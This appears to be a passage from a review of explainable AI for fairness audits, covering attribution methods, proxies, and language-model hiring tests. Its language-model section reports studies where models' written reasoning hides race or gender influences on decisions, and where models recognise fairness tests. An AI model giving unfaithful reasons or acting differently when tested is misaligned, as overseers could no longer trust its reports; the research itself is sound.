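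General faithfulness scores were a poor guide to which method to use. One standard test measures how the prediction changes when the words with the highest attributions are masked, and another when only those words are kept. On BERT, the method DecompX did best on both tests, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention did much worse on both, yet had a correlation of 0.62. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, whereas detecting unfair predictions depends only on the identity words. They advise against choosing a method for fairness work by its faithfulness scores.

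### Reducing bias and choosing between models

The team also used explanations during training. They added a penalty for relying on identity words to the usual penalty for wrong labels:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

A larger α penalises reliance on identity words more heavily. With Integrated Gradients as the explanation method, BERT's accuracy on the race comments fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The gap between the shares of toxic comments it missed about Black people and about white people shrank from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points. However, when the team chose the settings to equalise false positive rates instead, the gap in those rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points. Other explanation methods also generally reduced bias with little loss of accuracy, and combining the penalty with older techniques often worked even better.

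They then tested whether explanations could pick the fairest of several versions of a model. For each encoder model, they used the original and six versions trained to be less biased. For each text-generating model, they used four versions with different prompts. They ranked the versions by how much, according to the explanations, each relied on identity words on average in a few hundred comments, and compared this ranking with the unfairness they measured on new comments. As a baseline, they ranked the versions by swapping the identity words in the first set of comments. The baseline ranking was perfect for the text-generating models. No explanation method consistently matched the baseline, and explanations often took more computing time.

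Explanations can find unfair predictions but can't find the fairest model. Suppose that in model A two comments have reliance scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and swapping the group changes the predictions by 2 and 4 points. In model B the reliance scores are 0.5 and 1.0, and the changes are 1 and 2 points. In both models the comment with the higher reliance score has the more unfair prediction. But average reliance is lower in A, so someone comparing the models by that average would choose A, although B is fairer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch arises because techniques that reduce bias also change how the attributions behave, so the scores are comparable within a model but much less so between models.

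These results concern individual unfairness. When the team tried to predict gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups, neither the explanations nor the swapping test did better than chance. One kind of fairness can also improve while the other gets worse. When the team trained BERT on extra copies of the comments with the groups swapped, average individual unfairness for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap in missed toxic comments widened from 10 to 18 points. Someone who checked only the model's reliance on identity words would probably have concluded that it had become fairer.

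### When methods disagree

Practitioners have known for years that explanation methods can disagree, and the spread of results in the table is an example. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

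The researchers then compared six methods on several models. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with twenty inputs, and more still on news text. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

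Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, even on a score as simple as 2a + b. For a person with a = 1 and b = 5, the gradient ranks a first because the score rises by 2 for each unit of a and by only 1 for each unit of b. Another common method, which multiplies the gradient by the input's value, ranks b first because b contributes 5 points to this person's score and a contributes 2. Both rankings are correct, as the two versions of the Shapley value were in the lending example. But if a is a protected attribute, a company could pick the method that makes it look less important without publishing a false number.

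*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but several methods can agree and still miss the same fault. It seems better to state the question first and then test which method answers it, as Wang and colleagues did.

### What an attribution of zero can hide

In the previous section, a lender's model ignored group membership, so the interventional Shapley value for group was zero. However, a zero value does not prove that a model ignores an input, even when the model is very simple.

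Suppose a lender's model uses only age. The chance of approval is 80% up to age 35, falls steadily to 20% at age 45 and stays there. If applicants are spread evenly between 25 and 55, the average chance is 50%, the same as a 40-year-old's. Shapley attributions add up to the difference between an applicant's chance and the average, so age gets an attribution of zero for the 40-year-old, even though it is the model's only input and each extra year around 40 lowers the chance of approval by 6 percentage points.

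Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every method with two properties. A complete method gives attributions with the same total as Shapley values:

Σ φj = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A linear method treats inputs separately when the model does. If the model adds up one curve per input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

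The theorem imagines a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near one person, for instance "the prediction doesn't change with age" and "the prediction falls with age". Let specificity be the chance that the user correctly accepts the first description, and sensitivity the chance that the user correctly accepts the second, each for the worst possible model that fits the description. Then

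specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. So without further assumptions, using the attribution is not guaranteed to work better than guessing.

The proof works by changing the model's predictions for people unlike the one being explained. In the age example, raising the approval rate for everyone over 50 would raise the average, and the 40-year-old's attribution would drop below zero, although nothing had changed for anyone near 40. Changes of this kind can produce any attribution.

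The proof assumes, first, that the input varies over a range and that the comparison population includes people outside the part the user is asking about. Second, it assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the person in question and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

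Sex and race usually enter a model as categories, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A Shapley value of zero can still mislead. Suppose being a woman raises the chance of approval by 10 points for people with long credit histories and lowers it by 30 points for people with short ones, and all four combinations of sex and history are equally common. For a woman with a long history, learning her sex first moves the expected prediction down by 5 points from the overall average, because being a woman lowers the chance by 10 points on average across both kinds of history. Learning her sex after her credit history moves the prediction up by 5 points. The interventional Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, even though being a woman raised her chance of approval by 10 points.

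A worst-case theorem doesn't show that attributions usually fail, because the models people train aren't arbitrary. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attributions on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They used the attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tables, better results were possible with plain gradients and with LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to predictions near one case. On images, every method was close to guessing. In the hate speech results, KernelSHAP was nearly useless on Qwen3-4B, which is consistent with the theorem, but Integrated Gradients did fairly well on BERT.

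They propose instead defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. To learn whether age matters for the 40-year-old, an auditor can change the age to 39 and 41 and see whether the prediction changes. The swapping test for hate speech changes words in the same way.

### Explanations that look fairer than the model

Imitation models can leave out the difference between groups that an auditor is looking for. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that approves people in group 0 if their score is above 6 and people in group 1 if it is above 5. If the groups are equally large, an explanation that uses one threshold for everyone will put it at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. If one group is larger, the threshold moves towards that group's. When the researchers ran LIME on data where the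 minority made up 27% of people, the explanation's threshold was close to the majority's.

Suppose scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the model approves 40% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The explanation, with its single threshold of 5.5, approves 45% of each. It agrees with the model for 95% of people in each group, but a fairness audit that relied on it would miss the model's 10-point gap in approval rates.

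Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved how these quantities relate. Let B be the original model, E the simpler one, and "gap" the difference in approval rates between groups 1 and 0:

gap(E) − gap(B) = mean of (E − B) in group 1 − mean of (E − B) in group 0

In the example, the explanation's approval rate is 5 percentage points too low for group 1 and 5 points too high for group 0, so the measured gap is 10 points too small. An audit that only counted how often the explanation agreed with the model would miss this, because agreement is 95% in both groups and doesn't show the direction of the errors.

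The researchers also measured how often explanations agree with the model for different groups, using four datasets on income, passing the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. The largest difference was on the bar exam data, where LIME's explanations of a neural network agreed with it 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than for people overall. In other cases the difference was tiny. On the reoffending data, for example, it was never more than 1 point with LIME. The worst-served group wasn't always the minority. Training the explanations to do better on difficult cases or on smaller groups helped in some settings but didn't remove the differences.

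SHAP showed no difference between groups when the researchers used all the inputs, but differences appeared when they kept only some. The result with all the inputs means less than it seems to, because the total of SHAP's attributions matches the model by design, as it did for the 40-year-old. A correct total doesn't establish that the individual attributions support a conclusion about the model, and a fairness audit usually depends on whether they do.

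### Whether outside access can ever be enough

Popoola and Sheppard argue that better methods wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Their survey defines a fair explanation as one that doesn't depend on the protected attribute among people who are alike in every relevant respect:

P(E | R = r, A = a) = P(E | R = r, A = b)

Some explanation methods can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. According to one argument, these methods can't certify procedural fairness, because for any such method there is a fair model and an unfair one that produce the same explanations. In the proof sketch, the unfair model matches the fair one on every input the auditor tries and differs elsewhere.

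The argument has a gap if taken literally, because the definition concerns the explanations themselves. If two models get the same explanation for every person, both satisfy the definition or both violate it. The claim makes more sense if procedural fairness refers to how the model actually weighs the inputs, and the explanation is evidence about that. The claim is then correct for an auditor who has tried only some of the possible inputs, because the results don't determine what the model does with the rest.

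The share of possible cases an auditor can test depends on the number of inputs. If a model uses ten yes-or-no facts, only 1,024 different applications are possible, and an auditor can run all of them. If changing the entry for sex never changes a prediction, the auditor has proved that the predictions don't depend on that entry. With 46 yes-or-no facts, as many inputs as the pneumonia dataset had, there are about 70 trillion possible cases.

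An auditor can't try that many cases, but can test a random sample. If 3,000 cases chosen at random from real applicants show no fault, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one applicant in 1,000 has one. This doesn't guarantee that no applicant has one, but it is substantial evidence, which the survey's conclusion barely allows for. The auditor must be able to recognise a fault, the sample must resemble the people the model will be used on, and the model must behave the same way during the audit as in use. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, and Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that those affected then can't use the explanations to contest a decision.

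Access to the model's internals removes part of the problem, because the weights determine its prediction for every possible input. If the model is a short list of rules, an auditor can read the answer directly from them. A large neural network has too many weights for anyone to understand by reading them, so the auditor still needs a way to summarise them. Internal access also matters if "procedure" means the calculation and not just its results. Two models could give the same prediction for every input even though only one infers each applicant's likely race from their address as an intermediate step. An auditor could not tell them apart by querying them, but might be able to by inspecting their internals.

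A second obstacle, with any kind of access, is that someone has to decide which facts are relevant, as with Dwork and colleagues' measure of similarity. Changing one entry on the form also doesn't test counterfactual fairness, which depends on what else the protected attribute causes. Popoola and Sheppard accept that inspecting weights, training data and internal representations gives stronger guarantees than explanations made from outside the model, but they argue that even this can't establish whether a model is fair without assumptions about causes.

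### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Finding a fault takes much less evidence than showing that there is none. If an explanation faithfully describes a model and shows that an applicant lost points for being a woman, that one case proves that the model uses sex against somebody. To prove that it never does, an auditor has to cover every case, by trying them all or by analysing the calculation itself. Popoola and Sheppard write that an audit based on outside explanations gives a lower bound on procedural fairness. "A lower bound on unfairness" would be more accurate, since an auditor who finds five faults knows that there are at least five.

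The asymmetry holds for rules that a single case can break, such as "never count sex against an applicant", but not for group criteria like equal approval rates. An auditor can't infer a rate from one refusal, so they need the records of many decisions either to find a gap between groups or to rule one out.

Reliable detection also depends on the explanation being faithful. An unfaithful explanation can raise a false alarm, and so can an accurate one if the reader misunderstands what it measures. For example, conditional Shapley values differed between two applicants whom the lender had treated identically. An auditor who finds a suspicious attribution should therefore change the input and rerun the model before alleging unfairness. Explanations are good for deciding where to look. On Qwen3-4B, the 2,000 flagged comments contained nearly all the measured unfairness.

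The 2,000 comments without a flag are harder to interpret. Swapping the race changed their predictions by an average of only 0.09 points, but the average would be the same if three predictions had moved by 60 points each and the other 1,997 hadn't moved at all.

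## Language models: stated reasons and internal representations

If a loan form has an entry for sex, an auditor can change that entry and rerun the model. A résumé has no such entry, but a language model processes the whole text, and a name, pronoun, college or club may reveal the applicant's sex or race. Models can also pick up hints that a person would miss. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mention the patient's race. They compared pairs of notes, one on a Black patient and one on a white patient, and found that one internal signal in a small Google language model was stronger for the Black patient 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

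Language models also give reasons in words. A model that screens job applicants can write a paragraph about each one's skills and experience, called a chain of thought, before it answers yes or no. This text is appealing as an explanation because it comes with every decision and anyone can read it, but it is good evidence about fairness only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

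### A hiring test with realistic detail

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real IT résumés and made copies that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or white man or woman. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One instruction explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them.

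Earlier studies had found such instructions sufficient. Karvonen and Marks found the same in a plain version of the test, where gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's page and yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps reached 12 points.

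Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

The size of the gap was hard to predict from the prompt. The race gap with Meta's page disappeared when the three commercial models wrote out their reasoning first, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

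Removing names wouldn't solve the problem. In another test, on downloadable models, the researchers added one line to anonymous résumés about membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory, mostly white colleges in the same two cities. A college signals more than race, including prestige, so this test alone can't show that the models were responding to race.

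### Reasons that leave out the influence

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reported that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Karvonen and Marks checked for this in hiring, in settings where interview rates clearly differed by race or gender. They searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender as a reason.

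They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, the model chose Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning did not acknowledge either in any of these cases.

In one pair, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker had the same résumé, which showed long experience in military IT. In its reasoning about Williams, the model called the résumé's format unpolished but found that "the core IT skills are transferable", and it recommended an interview. For Baker, it cited the outdated format and the lack of experience at modern technology companies, and it rejected him.

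A recruiter who read only one of these texts would have no reason to suspect anything. The stated reasons all concern the job, and some may have influenced the decision. But they don't explain why the same background counted as a strength for one candidate and a weakness for the other. One pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, but chance is very unlikely to produce a 10-point gap across a whole set of résumés.

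Ahsan and Wallace gave two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. When they artificially strengthened an internal signal associated with Black patients, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a signal for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' written reasoning never gave race as a factor, and in one case it cited the patient's stress and medication instead. The experiment shows that written reasoning can omit a cause that the researchers had introduced themselves. It doesn't measure how much race usually matters, because the intervention was much cruder than anything in ordinary use.

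In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for such omissions. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions. The system then creates pairs of applications that differ in one factor and tests whether the decisions change more often in one direction than the other. It reports a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

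Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Gender and race affected decisions in all three tasks without the models mentioning them. These effects were usually between 2 and 6 percentage points and favoured women and minority applicants. The researchers also found factors they hadn't listed in advance, such as formal writing, which made both Gemma 3 models approve more loans. They call any systematic effect a bias and leave open whether a given bias is unfair.

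Models differed greatly in how often they mentioned such factors. GPT-4.1 mentioned one factor related to race in 6% of its responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background in its loan decisions only to call it irrelevant. The system counts this disclaimer as a mention and removes the factor from its list, even if the factor did change the decisions. A reader might find the disclaimer reassuring, but it is no better evidence of fairness than not mentioning the factor at all.

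If a model's reasoning cites race in favour of an applicant, an auditor has something specific to test. But the auditor learns very little when the reasoning doesn't mention race, and still has to compare matched applications.

The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model for reasons makes its decisions fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymous résumés with subtle cultural hints. When the models compared candidates directly, asking for a rationale reduced disparities in nine models and increased them in the other nine. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found no reliable benefit in older models either, and asking for reasons made those models hire fewer people overall.

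### Changing what the model represents

If the written reasons are unreliable, researchers can look inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these activations that differs by race or gender, and removed the difference. Their method has four steps, which they carried out for each layer:

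1. Run the model on short artificial texts about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it usually varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. When the model processes a résumé, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

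The product v·u measures how far an activation lies along the direction. Suppose the average is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5 or 2.5 to 4 and changes nothing at right angles to that direction. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every word.

The edit cut the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also worked in the college test, even though the directions came from texts that didn't use colleges to signal race. This is the best evidence that the models were partly responding to race when they favoured Howard and Morehouse graduates.

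The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure how much the edit reduced the model's general ability. They also recorded how the edit changed the share of all candidates the model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
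| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias. This is hard to believe for Gemma 3 12B, where acceptance rose by 13.5 points. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to the higher group's rate adds only 6 points to the average. A second 12-point gap, for gender, would bring the total to 12 points, which is still less than 13.5. The edit probably also changed how strict the model was with everyone.

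The edit shows that whatever these directions represent contributed to the decisions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a model can hold information about race without using it. But the directions may represent more than race and gender. Names also carry information about class and education, and the edit would remove any of that information that lies along the same directions.

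The edit doesn't show that the remaining grounds for a decision are fair. An edited model could still reject good candidates because their résumés look old-fashioned. The edit also doesn't establish that equal interview rates are the right standard. In this test, equal rates mean that changing the name on a résumé makes no difference on average. Real applicants have different résumés, so an employer could pass the test and still interview one group much less often.

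### Features and circuits

The edit requires researchers to know in advance which attribute to look for. An older line of work tries to find unwanted influences that nobody has named. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. For any one word, most of the fᵢ are zero. People label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour of the model.

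In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method to correct a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. They deliberately trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by learning either occupation or gender. Before the correction, on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, it got the occupation right 61.9% of the time and predicted "professor" for men and "nurse" for women 87.4% of the time.

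The team estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's performance and found a circuit of 67 features. They read examples for each one and judged that 55 had nothing to do with the occupation, including some that promoted language associated with women. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on occupation to 88.5%, and the predictions then matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The team needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method for the same task that is faster and uses fewer features.

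This is one of the clearest cases of an explanation helping to fix a fault. As with the asthma rule, people had to decide which parts of the model were legitimate, but here the decision was easy because being a woman doesn't make someone a nurse. The model was also tiny by current standards.

Features are harder to interpret in medical notes. Ahsan and Wallace found that the feature for Black patients was active on the words "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Labels could also mislead. A public database labeled one feature as vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it was active on heart valve replacements.

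Removing the feature for Black patients worked well on a simple task. When the smaller model wrote fictional cases of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. But when the models had to assess risks or decide on pain treatment from a description of a patient, removing all the identified race features made no difference in three out of five tests and very little in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of the five. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes the representation of race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts. If so, removing it could also remove information the doctor needs.

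In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that a model approved applications at nearly equal rates across race, but its activations still differed by race. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or white Americans. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with white-associated names. The two applications got different decisions in 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one.

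The average difference in activations between the groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. The researchers multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the activations for approved applicants with white-associated names. In some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations for refused applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect. Sparse autoencoders didn't identify any features for race, even though the intervention showed that the activations contained this information.

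Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing a model's decisions isn't enough. This is a reasonable warning, since the models in Karvonen and Marks's study also looked fair until the prompt changed. But the 40-fold push to the model's activations was part of the experiment and doesn't occur when it assesses real applicants. The experiment shows that this model could use racial information to refuse a mortgage, although on average it didn't do so in the matched applications.

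### Conflicting results on newer models

Tests published in 2026 gave different results on whether language models still favour one group in hiring, and which group it is. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was Black-associated or white-associated. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white-associated names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every later model either favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3 points, or showed no clear gap. Most later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

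In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, a candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as any effect of race or gender that they measured.

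They also found that the models usually recognised an obvious test. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equally, and when asked what the request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. With better-disguised tests, they volunteered this only 2% of the time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. But a test with otherwise identical applications can't reveal a preference either, so the researchers relied on the disguised version for their rankings.

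These results don't directly contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without a company's culture page, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias in that kind of setting. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as a certificate of fairness. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender. However, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, even when instructed to ignore names and gender.

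The direction of a model's gender bias can also depend on the question. Gerszberg and colleagues found that older models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but that most of them offered women less money. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, also mostly older ones, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions. Part of the gap came from wording that the researchers had added to make the résumés realistic, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which gender a model favoured, depending on whether they asked only whom to interview or only what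 to pay.

Most of these tests also cover only race and gender. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations and stated each candidate's characteristics openly. After the training that teaches models to follow instructions and human preferences, the models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models compared before and after that training, all three effects grew. They also found that, in the final layer of one model, Olmo 3, the training had shifted the representations of women and Black candidates towards hiring and those of disabled candidates away from it.

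## Why a model that ignores the protected attribute may still be unfair

Suppose an entirely faithful explanation of a lender's model gives the protected attribute no weight. Some people would call the model fair on that ground alone, an idea known as fairness through unawareness. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), the only condition is that decisions make no explicit use of a protected attribute. A model without the attribute among its inputs passes automatically, so an auditor could check this from the list of inputs. An explanation is useful for this test only if the attribute is an input and the auditor needs to know whether the model uses it.

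*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer who removes gender and ethnicity from résumés. According to the paper, this is generally not enough, because other facts, such as where someone lives, can carry the same information.

### A lender that looks only at area

Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in area H and no one who lives in area L. In H, 90% of people repay, compared with 60% in L, and these rates are the same for both groups. But 80% of group 1 lives in H, compared with 30% of group 2. For every 100 applicants from each group, the numbers are:

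| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live in H (approved) and would repay | 72 | 27 |
| Live in H (approved) and would default | 8 | 3 |
| Live in L (refused) and would repay | 12 | 42 |
| Live in L (refused) and would default | 8 | 28 |

The lender approves 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. Among people who would repay, it approves 72 of 84 in group 1 (86%) and 27 of 69 in group 2 (39%). Among people who would default, it approves 8 of 16 (50%) and 3 of 31 (10%).

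A complete explanation of this model is that its decisions depend only on area, not on group. This shows that the model is unaware of group and applies one rule to everyone. It doesn't show whether the model satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. The model fails all three by a wide margin, but it would pass them, with the same explanation, if both groups were spread evenly over the two areas.

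The model satisfies calibration, since 90% of the people it approves in each group repay. But we know this from the repayment records, not from the explanation.

The explanation does help to find where the gap comes from. Let p_H and p_L be the chances of approval in each area. For any rule that uses only area,

gap in approval rates = (0.8 − 0.3) × (p_H − p_L)

This lender has p_H = 1 and p_L = 0, so the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap disappears only if p_H = p_L, which means ignoring area as well. A lender that wants equal approval rates but still prefers residents of H has to take group into account. For example, it could keep its rule for group 1 and approve everyone in group 2 who lives in H, plus 50 of the 70 who live in L. It would then approve 80% of each group, but residents of L would have a 71% chance of a loan if they were in group 2 and no chance if they were in group 1.

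Deck and colleagues say that a low weight on the protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for equality between groups. They found earlier work that had treated a low weight as a guarantee of demographic parity. Of the two lenders, one gives group membership no weight and has a large gap between groups, while the other uses it openly and has no gap.

They also point out, following Reuben Binns, that fairness through unawareness assumes that groups differ in their inputs because of personal choices rather than structural injustice. Whether this lender can fairly judge people by where they live depends partly on why the two groups live apart, which the explanation doesn't show.

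### Redundant encoding

Guessing "group 1" for residents of H and "group 2" for residents of L would correctly identify 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 2. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding, meaning that other inputs contain the information the lender left out. They describe redlining as a well-known form of discrimination that works this way. They also warn that years of online activity might contain a person's group membership "embedded holographically", spread across the whole record. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect without anyone knowing it exists, and they think it would make decisions even harder to explain.

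Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, describes why it is difficult to remedy unfairness by deleting the proxies. If the law forbade a lender to use zip codes or attendance at a women's college, training would pick up other traits that correlate with race and sex, perhaps slightly less well. If the law forbade those too, training would pick up others. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training selects whatever predicts repayment.

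Deleting one input can do little to stop a model from inferring the protected attribute. Suppose a model has 25 yes-or-no inputs, and each is "yes" for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. The groups are equally large, and the inputs are independent within each group. Guessing someone's group from one input is right 60% of the time, while guessing from the majority of all 25 is right 85% of the time. Deleting one input lowers this to 84%, and deleting ten lowers it to 79%. In a list of feature attributions, each of the 25 inputs might look minor and harmless.

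It is therefore better to test what the inputs reveal together. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. They scored it by how often it correctly ranked a random pair of people, one from each group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays, 0.935 for sex in a dataset on income, and 0.694 for race in the COMPAS data. In the lending example, area alone would score 0.75, so even a moderate proxy can produce a gap of 50 points. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* likewise proposes a test, called equal treatment, that covers the statistical relations between all the inputs and the protected attribute.

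Deleting proxies can still do some good. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the income training data as low earners. The model then missed more of the women who really had high incomes, and the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women it correctly identified rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. When the researchers removed the inputs most closely correlated with sex, one at a time, the false labels widened the gap less, because the model was less able to infer who was a woman and so to learn that women earn less.

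But deleting proxies may shift part of the harm to other people instead of removing it. In a dataset on employment with weak proxies for ethnicity, false labels for the disadvantaged group barely widened the gap, partly because the model also began to miss more people in the advantaged group. Deletion also reduces accuracy. If the lender in the example stopped using area, the gap would close, but the lender could no longer tell good risks from bad ones.

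People also disagree about which inputs to delete, because they disagree about what a proxy is. Hellman sorts the existing answers into three families, which give different verdicts on the lender's use of area:

- On one statistical account, an input is a proxy if it predicts the target only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Area is then not a proxy, because it predicts repayment equally well within each group.
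- On a historical account, area is a proxy if past discrimination explains why the groups live in different places.
- On an account based on intentions, area is a proxy only if the lender chose it in order to select by group.

The model and its explanation are the same in all three cases. Hellman argues that to call an input a proxy is to say we should treat it as if it were the protected attribute, so the choice between these accounts depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes.

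### When using the attribute is fairer

In the lending example, knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve the prediction once the lender knows the area. In other cases, the same input predicts different outcomes for two groups, and a model that ignores group will be wrong about both groups.

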